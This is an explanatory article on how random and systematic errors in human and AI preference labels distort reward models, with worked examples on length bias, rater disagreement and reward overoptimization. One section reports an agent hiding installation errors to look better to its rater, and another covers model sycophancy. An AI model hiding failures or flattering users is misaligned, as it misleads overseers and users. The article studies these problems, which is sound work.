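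The main difficulty is knowing the error rate ε. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), a paper on learning from wrong labels, describes the need for known error rates as the bottleneck in applying these methods and tries to remove it. Both Natarajan's and Chowdhury's groups suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on data held out from training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead models the uncertainty in the preference probabilities, and reports better robustness to noisy preferences than existing versions of DPO.

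### Raters who favour a property of the response

Now suppose that raters make no random mistakes but like long responses more than they should. Let r be the true score and ℓ the length, and let raters add β points per unit of length. Their choices then follow

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B) + β(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)]))

Adding βℓ to r gives every response a new score, r + βℓ. The difference between the new scores of A and B is the quantity in square brackets, so the new score predicts the raters' choices perfectly. With enough varied data, a reward model that can represent length will learn r + βℓ instead of r. The bias then leaves no misfit that would reveal it, just as a measurement error proportional to x left none when it changed the slope of a fitted line.

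For example, suppose the longer of two responses is truly 0.5 points worse, but raters give it a length bonus of 0.8. The reward model learns that it is 0.3 points better. Random flips can change about as many labels without reversing the order:

| Labels | Share of choices for the longer response | Learned score of the longer response minus the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 38% | −0.50 |
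| 20% flipped at random | 43% | −0.30 |
| Length bonus of 0.8 | 57% | +0.30 |

The length bonus changes about 20 of every 100 choices, all in favour of the longer response. Random flips also change 20 of every 100, but they go in both directions, so the share of choices for the longer response rises by only 5 percentage points. Collecting more choices from the same raters would make each learned difference more precise without moving it closer to −0.5.

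Testing the reward model on new choices by these raters wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a biased model would do better than an accurate one. For this pair, a model that favours the longer response would agree with 57% of the new choices, while one with the true scores would agree with 43%.

Length may also have real value, for instance because longer answers explain more. If each unit of length is truly worth w points, the reward model learns w + β, and we can't tell from the comparisons how much of the total is bias. Removing length from the model's inputs might not solve this, because the model could still use properties that correlate with length, such as the number of examples.

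By contrast, a bias toward the prompt's topic does no harm, because it raises both responses' scores equally and cancels out when they are compared, as a rater's constant harshness does.

### Random mistakes that favour one side

Individual mistakes can be random and still have a systematic effect. Suppose raters wrongly choose the longer response in 30% of the cases where they should choose the shorter, but make the opposite mistake in only 10% of cases. If p is the probability that a careful rater would choose the longer response, then

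recorded probability = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.3

A tie, with p = 0.5, now looks like a 60% preference for the longer response. The longer response wins most of the recorded choices whenever p exceeds one third, so when p is between one third and one half, the recorded choices reverse the true order. Natarajan and colleagues show more generally that unequal flip rates move the point where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. Their corrected loss can handle unequal rates, but only if the developer knows both rates and which side each applies to.

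Correcting with a single average error rate can increase the bias. A developer who assumes that 20% of all labels are wrong would convert the recorded 60% into (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%. The learned difference between two equally good responses would rise from 0.41 to 0.69. This happens because the correction undoes the shrinkage by moving all recorded preferences further from 50%, including those caused by bias.

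### Pooling raters who differ

The effect of pooling depends on how raters' biases are distributed. Take the longer response that is truly 0.5 points worse. If half the raters give length a bonus of 0.8 and the other half a penalty of 0.8, the group chooses the longer response 39% of the time. The learned difference is −0.43, close to the truth, so the opposing biases act much like random noise. But if half the raters give a bonus of 1.6 and the others none, the learned difference is +0.26, nearly the same as if everyone gave a bonus of 0.8.

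Pooling can also distort the result when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 70% of raters consider a joking answer 1 point better than a serious one, while 30% consider it 4 points worse. The average opinion is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, in favour of the serious answer. But the reward model is trained on the raters' choices rather than these scores. The first group chooses the joking answer 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, which is 52% overall. The learned difference is therefore +0.07, slightly in favour of the joking answer.

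This happens because a choice has the same weight however strongly the rater feels. Once a group chooses the serious answer 98% of the time, a stronger dislike of jokes hardly changes the pooled choices. Whether +0.07 is an error depends on what the developer wants the reward model to represent. It is wrong as an average of the raters' scores, but it correctly predicts which answer will win a vote. Averaging scores across people is also disputable, because a difference of 4 points may reflect a very consistent rater rather than one who cares four times as much.

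### Rare but arbitrary mistakes

Some mistakes are neither random nor common, such as those of a few careless or malicious raters. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, designed a method called R³M for this situation. It gives each comparison its own adjustable error δ, so that

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response + δ]))

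If every δ could vary freely, the errors could explain all the data and the scores would mean nothing. R³M therefore adds a penalty of λ times the size of each δ to the loss, which keeps most of them at zero. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting each δ to

δ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (chosen score − rejected score), 0}

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so δ is zero if the reward model agrees with the recorded choice. If the chosen response trails by 3 points, δ becomes 3, and the comparison affects the scores only as much as a tie would. In the ordinary loss, a comparison pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. For this comparison, R³M reduces that strength from 0.95 to 0.5.

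Bukharin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error of the learned reward is at most proportional to

4s/n + C × (number of possible prompt–response pairs)/n

where s is the number of corrupted labels, n the total number and C a constant. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first is proportional to the share of labels that are corrupt. For the whole bound to approach zero, the number of corrupted labels has to grow more slowly than the dataset. If it grows from 100 to 1,000 while the dataset grows from 10,000 to a million, the share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If 5% of labels are always corrupt, the bound never falls below a fixed level. The proof doesn't show that the method must fail in that case, only that it no longer guarantees success.

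A shared length bias violates the assumption of rare errors more seriously, because it affects every comparison between responses of different lengths. R³M could represent the bias by giving each of these comparisons a nonzero δ, but each δ would add to the penalty. Changing the weight of length in the reward model fits the same choices without adding to the penalty, so training favors this over treating the bias as an error.

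### Finding wrong labels by their disagreement

R³M improved results on real preference data. Bukharin and colleagues combined it with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet then judged the trained models' responses against the original model's. For dialogue, R³M won 64.1% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 59.9%. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. R³M treated 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as corrupt, and Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the others.

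To find suspect labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dataset in different random orders and averaged the differences between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the comparisons, the average contradicted the recorded choice. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels in the 500 validation comparisons where the average contradicted the label most strongly, and with 96% in the 500 where it supported the label most strongly. Reward models trained only on the most strongly contradicted fifth of the data did worse than guessing. Reversing those labels before training improved the results considerably, which suggests that many of them were wrong.

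Both methods judge a label by whether it fits the pattern in the other labels. This works if most labels for that kind of comparison are right. In the length-bonus example, however, the reward model learns that the longer response is better, so the labels from the 43% of raters who correctly choose the shorter one look like mistakes. Reversing them would turn a 57% preference for the longer response into a unanimous one. Agreement with GPT-4 is a useful outside check, but only for biases that GPT-4 doesn't share.

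### Which wrong labels do the most damage?

In addition to testing R³M on real data, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots with three kinds of artificial error. Raters were simulated too, and compared short clips of the robots' movements. Because the simulator supplied a true reward, the researchers could produce correct labels and control how they went wrong:

- Stochastic errors were most common when two clips were about equally good. A temperature τ controlled their frequency by dividing every true difference in the Bradley–Terry rule.
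- Myopic raters gave more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount of 0.5, each step counted half as much as the one after it.
- For "irrational" errors, the researchers reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true differences in each batch.

The table shows how well the trained robots performed, where 1 is the performance of a robot trained on the true reward. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

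| Errors in the labels | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, τ = 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Myopic, discount 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Clearest 6.25% of pairs reversed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Clearest 12.5% reversed | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Clearest 25% reversed | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

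Reversing the clearest quarter of the labels almost completely prevented learning. Flipping the same number at random would have given ε = 0.25, which halves small differences in score but keeps their order. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much they harm learning. Pairs with large differences have the most influence on the fit, much as the reading at x = 3 influenced the slope of the line more than the reading at x = 1. R³M helped a little in this case, but neither method produced a useful robot.

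Stochastic errors, by contrast, fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. At τ = 3, every true difference is divided by three, so unlimited data would still give the correct order. The lower performance probably came from having too little data to distinguish such small differences from chance.

The myopic raters are the closest of the three to a human bias. Their judgements depended on when something happened in a clip, but the reward model scored each moment without information about its place in the clip. The model therefore couldn't reproduce the bias exactly, so some of the error remained as a misfit between its scores and the labels. This may explain why R³M, which is designed to detect misfits, improved the results. A reward model for text can measure length, so a length bias would leave no such misfit.

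### A study in which "systematic" errors did little harm

One recent experiment seems to show the reverse of the expected asymmetry. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses on a seven-point scale. A label of +3 means that one response is much better than the other, −3 that it is much worse, and 0 that the two are about equal. Each model learned a score for each response and the thresholds that divide score differences into the seven levels.

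The researchers then corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels in two ways. For "random label noise", they replaced each affected label with one of the seven levels at random. For "systematic shift noise", they moved each affected label by one level. They trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B on each version of the data and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

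| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

The shift had hardly any effect even when it changed every label, while random replacement steadily reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Each label described a comparison between two responses rather than a separate rating of each. The shift's small effect therefore can't be explained by an equal change to both ratings, which would cancel when they were compared.

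The researchers' definition of the shift explains this result. They moved each label up or down with equal probability, so the changes averaged to zero except at the ends of the scale. By the usual definition, this is random error. The shift could also turn a label of +1 into 0 or +2 but not −1, so it never reversed a preference. It therefore made the labels less accurate about how strongly people preferred a response, but preserved most of the information about which response they preferred.

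Three of the seven levels favour the other response, so randomly replacing 25% of the labels reversed about 11% of the preferences, and replacing all of them left no information. The results in between fit the calculation for random flips. With 75% of the labels replaced, the remaining quarter were still correct on average, and the model scored 0.722 on RewardBench, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

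Afsharrad and colleagues believe reward models are robust to shifts because the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. If raters exaggerate every preference, calling slightly better responses much better, the thresholds can move to compensate and leave the scores unchanged. But the same thresholds apply to every comparison, so they can't correct for a length bonus, which is large for some pairs and zero for others. The study therefore doesn't show that reward models are robust to biases that vary from pair to pair.

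The smaller differences in the table also need caution. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 0.808 to 0.846 as the share of shifted labels increased from 75% to 100%, probably because of variation between training runs. The fall from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels is about the same size. The researchers say that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but less certain on RewardBench. The drop to 0.722 is much harder to attribute to chance.

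### How realistic are simulated mistakes?

Researchers simulated biased raters before these studies. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, tests reinforcement learning methods with simulated raters who make mistakes, skip comparisons between very similar or very different clips, or pay more attention to recent events. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, cite it as evidence that methods for learning from human feedback perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Afzali and colleagues for handling errors that depend on the content of the responses and come from several sources.

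In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned scores with the true ones, as in a parameter recovery test, but they learn only what happens if people make the simulated mistakes. Lindner and El-Assady consider B-Pref a promising step, but point out that it uses no human data and that none of its simulated raters is based on research into cognitive biases. They argue that models of human feedback should allow for differences between people, the setting in which someone gives feedback, and changes over time, such as a rater getting tired or learning more about the task.

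## Which systematic errors do human raters and AI judges make?

Researchers choose which mistakes simulated raters make, but to study real raters they first have to find the mistakes, usually without knowing the right answers. Asking the same person twice reveals only random errors, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, warns that annotators may all be mistaken even when they agree.

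Researchers test for one suspected bias at a time. They check whether raters' choices correlate with a property of the answers, or change that property and see whether the choices change. In human feedback, the average effects measured are often only a few percentage points, which matters little for a single choice but more for a large dataset.

### Preference for length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and calculated how closely its scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt.

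| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Answers written to be better or worse | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Only the WebGPT preferences came from people comparing two answers directly. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 55.7% preference for longer answers corresponds to a lead of just 0.23 points, yet a correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in the learned reward. Both can hold because a correlation measures how closely the reward follows length, not how many points length adds. A small length bonus can therefore cause most of the variation in scores if the reward model learns little else.

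This seems to have happened with WebGPT. The reward model predicted 61.5% of the human choices correctly, not much better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also found that the model's confidence stayed low on most of the training comparisons. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident mistakes.

The bias in the labels can be even smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

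These figures don't prove that raters made errors, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tries to separate the effect of length from that of information with a regression that includes both length and unique content, which is the share of one answer's meaning that the other doesn't cover. If length still has an effect when unique content is equal, that effect is more likely to be a bias.

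In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), people chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers therefore made new versions of the pairs in which the lower-quality answer was longer, and asked some of the same people to judge them.

Suppose, for example, that people choose the better answer 67% of the time when it is longer and 57% when it is shorter. If quality adds Q percentage points to a 50% baseline and length adds or subtracts L, then Q + L = 17 and Q − L = 7, so Q is 12 and L is 5. *JudgmentBench* cautions that even this design doesn't fully isolate length bias, since the rewritten answers may differ in quality as well as length.

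In medicine, preference can conflict with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses to clinical questions were longer but not safer. Higher preference scores went with lower scores on the safety-critical parts of a separate scoring guide.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φ had a value of +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer showed more of it. They then fitted

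P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃]))

Each weight α measures how much a feature affects the choice when the other features are equal. On new comparisons, the formula predicted 71.3% of the choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

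A bias of 6 percentage points is hard to detect in a small sample. A choice between two equally good answers has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standard error of the average is still 6 points after about 69 choices, or (50/6)². After 15,000 choices, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the bias is about fifteen times as large.

However, an answer that matches a user's preferences may just be a good answer, as when a vegetarian asks for recipes. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. For each one, a language model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the one a reward model scored highest.

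They compared these answers with short corrections and with corrections that explained the mistake. The reward model behind the chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The short corrections' lack of detail probably accounts for part of this gap, because the reward model usually scored explained corrections higher. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time.

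Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because they had not expressed the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, their mistakes show that they found the false answers convincing, not that they enjoyed agreement with their own views. They may have made more mistakes than they would with ordinary answers, because the false answers were the best of thousands of attempts.

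More recent studies have mostly measured the models rather than the raters. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that it does not evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. It was present in every version tested after post-training. This is consistent with an effect of human preferences but doesn't prove it, since post-training also teaches models to imitate example answers.

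### Confident wording

A researcher can check whether a rater missed a factual error because there is a right answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used such checks to test the effect of confident wording. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

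The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer, so the crowdworkers' bias reversed the apparent effect of cautious wording on accuracy. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instructions, and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

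Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and assertiveness. The correlation between the two was 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may also sound more confident.

Asking separate questions about accuracy and relevance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have affected their answers to the other questions.

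People may also respond to things that aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that faster responses may seem more reliable. A reward model that reads only text can't detect speed directly, but it could learn to favour the style of the fastest chatbots.

### Errors from what raters cannot see

Even a careful rater can make systematic errors when part of the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an AI agent that has to install a graphics driver and then a second package called CUDA, while the rater sees only the log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent skipped it, or the installation failed and the command hid the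 error.

Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing no mention of CUDA. To put numbers on the example, suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a skipped one 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6. A log without any mention of CUDA then seems worth −6p to the rater. If half of all attempts succeed, the average values are:

| Agent's choice | True value | Value to the rater | Value to the rater at p = ½ |
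|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −6p | −3 |
| Install normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 3 − 3p | 1.5 |

Hiding errors looks better to the rater than a normal installation whenever p is below two thirds. At p = ½, a reward model trained on unlimited choices by this rater would give hiding errors the highest average score, even though hiding errors is actually worth 1 point less than a normal installation. Adding raters who see the same log and have similar beliefs would not correct this.

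Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by making its work look better than it is. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent can then score higher by producing a long log, even if the rater would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best behaviour, it must involve at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

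Random noise in what the rater sees is less harmful. Lang and colleagues show that if the noise preserves the information about what happened, and the rater reasons correctly about it, unlimited choices still determine the true values up to a constant. But when two events leave identical logs, even a developer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly may be unable to tell their values apart. For example, the log of a successful CUDA installation is the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The choices determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Statisticians face the same problem when they try to separate a model's parameters from its discrepancy.

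The study's experiments used a simulated rater, so they don't show how often real people misread logs. Real raters do often lack information, though. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read.

### Answer order and length in AI judges

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour longer texts and answers in certain positions, and that human annotators sometimes do too.

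A developer can isolate the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose answer A is truly 0.5 points better than B, and the judge adds 0.5 points to whichever comes first. A reward model learns a difference of 1 point if A always comes first and 0 if A always comes second. If the order is random, the judge chooses A 73% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 62% overall, and the learned difference is 0.47. Random ordering therefore makes this bias behave much like random flips.

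Length can't be randomised so easily, because it belongs to the answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of AI judges that assess answers about images, measures length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that ignores length would score about zero if the two groups were equally difficult. The study applies the same measure to informativeness. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of comparisons, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

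If the two accuracies were 65% and 52%, for example, the judges would have been right about 88% of the time when the better answer was more informative, but only 16% of the time when it was less informative. A test set in which the more informative answer is usually better can therefore hide most of this bias.

Length can also distort tests for other biases. To limit this, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) excludes pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. It tests each bias on 500 pairs, and one of these tests makes an answer appear to have majority support. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) controls length by rewriting answers. One prompt makes an answer vaguer, and another makes it more specific again while keeping it about as long as the vague version.

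### Preference for similar models

AI judges tend to favour their own answers, so developers often use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by measuring how similar the judge is to the models it judges. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the observed accuracies would give the same answer if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

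The researchers posed 8,707 questions to 39 models, both as multiple choice and with free-text answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference solution. Across the models, a judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the model at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflected real ability, since more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

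AI judges can reverse a ranking when they give higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

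An AI judge without a reference solution relies on its own answer, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and another model is right on 60. Both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 18, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 18. The judge then accepts 58 + 0.6 × 18, or about 69, of the model's answers, 9 more than are correct.

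The judge instead underrates a model that is better than itself. Suppose the model is right on 90 questions, and it and the judge are both right on 78 and both wrong on 8. The judge then accepts 78 + 0.6 × 8, or about 83, of the model's answers. A true gap of 30 points between the two models shrinks to 14 in the judge's scores. In tests with real models, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated stronger ones.

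### How much does another judge add?

The 60% agreement in this example comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that two models on Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. On that leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models with the same architecture.

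These are rates of agreement, so they can't go directly into the formula for correlated raters. A third experiment measured a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

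At a correlation of 0.65, three judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones and ten judges to 1.5, and the limit for any number of judges is 1/0.65, or 1.54. A panel of three would reduce the typical random error by only about 12% compared with a single judge. The calculation leaves out any harshness or leniency that all the judges share, because correlation doesn't measure average differences.

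However, 0.65 may be too high, because a mistake in the human rating affects the measured error of every model in the same way. If human mistakes account for a share s of the variance of the measured errors, and are unrelated to the models' own errors, the true correlation between those errors is (0.65 − s)/(1 − s).

| Share of variance from human ratings | True correlation between models | Maximum equivalent number of judges |
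|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Half | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Adding judges therefore helps more if the human ratings were unreliable, but even then a large panel would help only as much as a few independent judges. These results cover only résumé screening, and the correlation may be different for chatbot answers.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In all three of Kim and colleagues' datasets, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, errors are more strongly correlated among current models.

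### When diversity helps

A mixed panel can still reduce biases that differ between judges. Suppose one judge adds 0.5 points to answers from company X's models and another adds 0.5 to answers from company Y's. Averaging their scores gives each company a bonus of 0.25, so the comparison between X and Y is fair. But a company without a judge on the panel would have a 0.25-point disadvantage against both.

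Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, below the weaker models' 79.2%, because the weaker models had already trained on the task. After training on the weaker models' answers, the stronger models reached 82.5%. The gain was larger when the two models' initial mistakes differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

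The stronger models didn't simply copy their supervisors' errors. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the stronger model could answer after training on correct labels. Models trained on the supervisors' answers got 71.9% of these questions right. Their existing knowledge seems to have protected them from many of the wrong labels.

### Disagreement that is not error

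Some of what these studies count as error may be a difference of opinion. Kim and colleagues note that judging résumés is subjective. If the models give more weight to formal qualifications than the human raters did, the difference counts as an error that all the models share, although some employers might weigh qualifications as the models do. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI.

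Repeated ratings can't show whether a stable preference, such as one for longer responses, is a bias or a value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two methods of making rewards less dependent on length also made them worse at predicting human preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

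## What changes when a policy is optimised against the learned reward?

Ordinary parameter estimation ends once the parameters are fitted. After fitting a reward model, a developer goes on to train a policy to produce the responses that score highest. This is rather like calibrating a thermometer and then searching for the places where it reads highest, which a forecaster doesn't do. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both kinds of response.

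Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which the developer tries to make as large as possible:

average score − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one and averaging over the policy's responses. The penalty weight τ limits this movement, because a policy that moves too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

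The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If τ is 0.5, overrating a response by 1 point makes it e², or about 7.4, times too likely relative to the others, and underrating it by 1 point makes it too unlikely by the same factor. So even if the reward model's errors average zero over the reference policy's responses, they will usually average above zero over the trained policy's.

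### The best of a hundred responses

Best-of-n sampling has the same effect without any training. The developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The highest score among 100 responses therefore averages √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5. To find how much of this is quality, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both parts are normal and have an average of zero,

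expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the 3.5 is quality and half is error.

| Responses (n) | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both with a standard normal distribution. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has a score of about 3.5 but a true quality of only about 1.8, while selecting by true quality would give about 2.5. With errors of this kind, the score exaggerates the improvement, but the chosen response's true quality still rises on average as the number of responses grows.

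### Fresh noise and frozen noise

If the error in the first score came from noise that changes with each scoring, such as a rater's occasional slips, scoring the chosen response a second time will give about 1.8 on average. A reward model with fixed parameters will give it 3.5 again.

Averaging repeated scorings therefore removes fresh noise. Averaging four scorings of every response before choosing the best of 100 would raise the chosen response's quality from 1.8 to 2.2, and averaging a hundred would raise it to almost 2.5. Extra scorings don't help with a fixed reward model, because it gives the same response the same score each time.

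Reinforcement learning automatically averages out random noise in the scores. In its basic form, each update raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to its score. Noise drawn independently for each score makes individual updates less accurate but doesn't change their average. An error in a fixed reward model biases every update in the same direction, so longer training does not remove its effect.

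Label noise starts out random but becomes fixed once the developer has fitted the reward model, because its effect is then part of the parameters. To see how much harm this does, suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many features, with a vector of weights w. Because of random label errors, the fitted weights are w + e. Now let training shift the policy's average features by a distance D in the direction that the fitted weights favour. With many features, e is nearly at right angles to w, so

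true gain ≈ D|w|² / √(|w|² + |e|²)

gain in score ≈ D√(|w|² + |e|²)

If e and w both have length 1, the true gain is 0.71D and the score rises by 1.41D, twice as much. This is the same ratio as in the best-of-100 example. Collecting four times as many labels and refitting the reward model divides |e|² by four, so the true gain rises to 0.89D and the gain in score falls to 1.12D.

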